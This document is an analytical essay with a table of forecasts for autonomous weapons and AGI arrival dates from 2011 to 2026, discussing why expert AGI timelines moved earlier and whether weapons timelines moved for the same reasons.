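| Series | Year | Source | Exact event | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2011 | UK Ministry of Defence | AI, which it thought most lawful autonomous attacks would need | 2016 to 2026 | Partly right on written tests, too early for human-level thinking |
| Weapons | 2011 | UK Ministry of Defence | Recognition of difficult objects, such as one person in a crowd | By 2020 or 2025 | Too optimistic about reliability in war |
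| Weapons | 2011 | US Air Force Research Laboratory chart | Fully autonomous swarms | 2025, as Human Rights Watch read it | Possible but unconfirmed |
| Weapons | 2012 | Human Rights Watch | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | 2032 to 2042, or sooner | "Sooner" was right, and the Harpy already qualified |
| Weapons | 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Drones that hunt people are feasible | Within years, not decades | Right |
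| Weapons | 2021 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | US military acknowledges a killing by an autonomous drone within a year | 0% | Closed, no result listed |
| Weapons | Before 2025 | Metaculus | Assassination by an autonomous weapon by 2025 | 38% | Closed, no result listed |
| Weapons | 2025 | Metaculus | "Slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035 | 80% | Open |
| AGI | 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2061 | Open |
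| AGI | 2022 | Grace and colleagues | The same | 50% by 2060 | Open |
| AGI | 2023 | Grace and colleagues | The same | 50% by 2047 | Open |
| AGI | 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Open |
| AGI | 2026 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 | Open |
| ASI | 2026 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI significantly surpasses humans in all domains | Median 2038 | Open |

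The 2061 and 2032 dates in the AGI rows come from different groups answering different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts changed their forecast. The first three rows come from AI researchers, who were asked when AI would do every task more cheaply than people. The 2032 date comes from security practitioners, who were asked when AI would match people. Only the surveys by Grace and colleagues used the same question with similar groups, and nearly all the change in those forecasts came between 2022 and 2023.

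Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two sources they cite is a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI. That is a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains, so two groups that gave the same year for these two events would be disagreeing.

### Why AGI dates moved earlier

The most likely reason for the jump in 2023 is that AI had improved faster than researchers expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers who had thought of fluent, general conversation as a distant goal could now test it. Grace and colleagues didn't survey exactly the same people both times, so part of the 13-year shift may be due to the change in respondents.

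Since then, forecasters have also been able to extrapolate METR's measure of task length, whose growth has recently sped up. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, and evidence of this led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier in November 2026. Some of the security practitioners said they had moved their own dates earlier within the past few months.

Few of the practitioners build AI, so many probably took their dates from AI companies and well-known forecasters. Several respondents distrusted those companies and accused them of manipulating the definition of AGI to attract investment. To the extent that practitioners borrowed their dates, the survey is weak evidence that the dates are right.

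Forecasters who use all their evidence well should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they have already allowed for any progress they can foresee. One large revision can be a reasonable response to surprising news. A group that keeps moving its dates earlier has probably been reacting too slowly, and its current dates may still be too late. But forecasters who have just been embarrassed by being too slow may overcorrect.

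### Did weapons dates move for the same reasons?

Nobody surveys similar experts every few years with the same question about weapons, so a shift like the one from 2060 to 2047 can't be measured. The forecasts of "20 to 30 years" in 2012 and "years, not decades" in 2015 don't show that expert opinion changed, because they came from different people and answered different questions. The first was about developing fully autonomous weapons, and the second was about whether small drones could feasibly hunt people.

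The Metaculus question about G-20 countries fielding fully autonomous weapons comes closest to a repeated forecast. However, its median barely moved during 2025, and it had too few forecasters to show a trend.

The two series have one cause in common, the large improvement in neural networks' image recognition in the 2010s, which made both camera-guided weapons and AGI seem nearer. This probably influenced the researchers who signed the 2015 letter, since they wrote that AI technology had "reached a point" where such weapons were feasible within years.

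But the language models that led experts to forecast AGI sooner in 2023 had little to do with the weapons that appeared in 2025. Russia could have built the V2U without them, since it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a program released in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. YOLOv5 suited the war because drones were cheap and jamming meant that both sides needed weapons that worked without a radio link.

The arrival of autonomous weapons also depends on money and institutions in a way that most AGI forecasts do not. In 2011, the UK Ministry of Defence thought that much of the technology it described already existed in experimental systems or would be available within about five years, but that Britain probably could not afford it that soon. Practitioners in 2026 had a similar view of the American armed forces. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them what would hold back military AI, they cited slow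 and outdated procurement in about a quarter of their answers, and incompatible data systems or a shortage of staff who understood AI in many others. A breakthrough at an AI company would not directly fix any of these problems, so AGI could arrive years earlier than expected without the weapons arriving earlier by as much.

For some autonomous weapons, the forecast arrival date ought to move with the date for artificial general intelligence. For example, a robot sentry that could tell a real surrender from a fake one would need broad judgement, and better general-purpose models might well bring it closer. Nobody seems to have asked experts when they expect such a sentry to exist.
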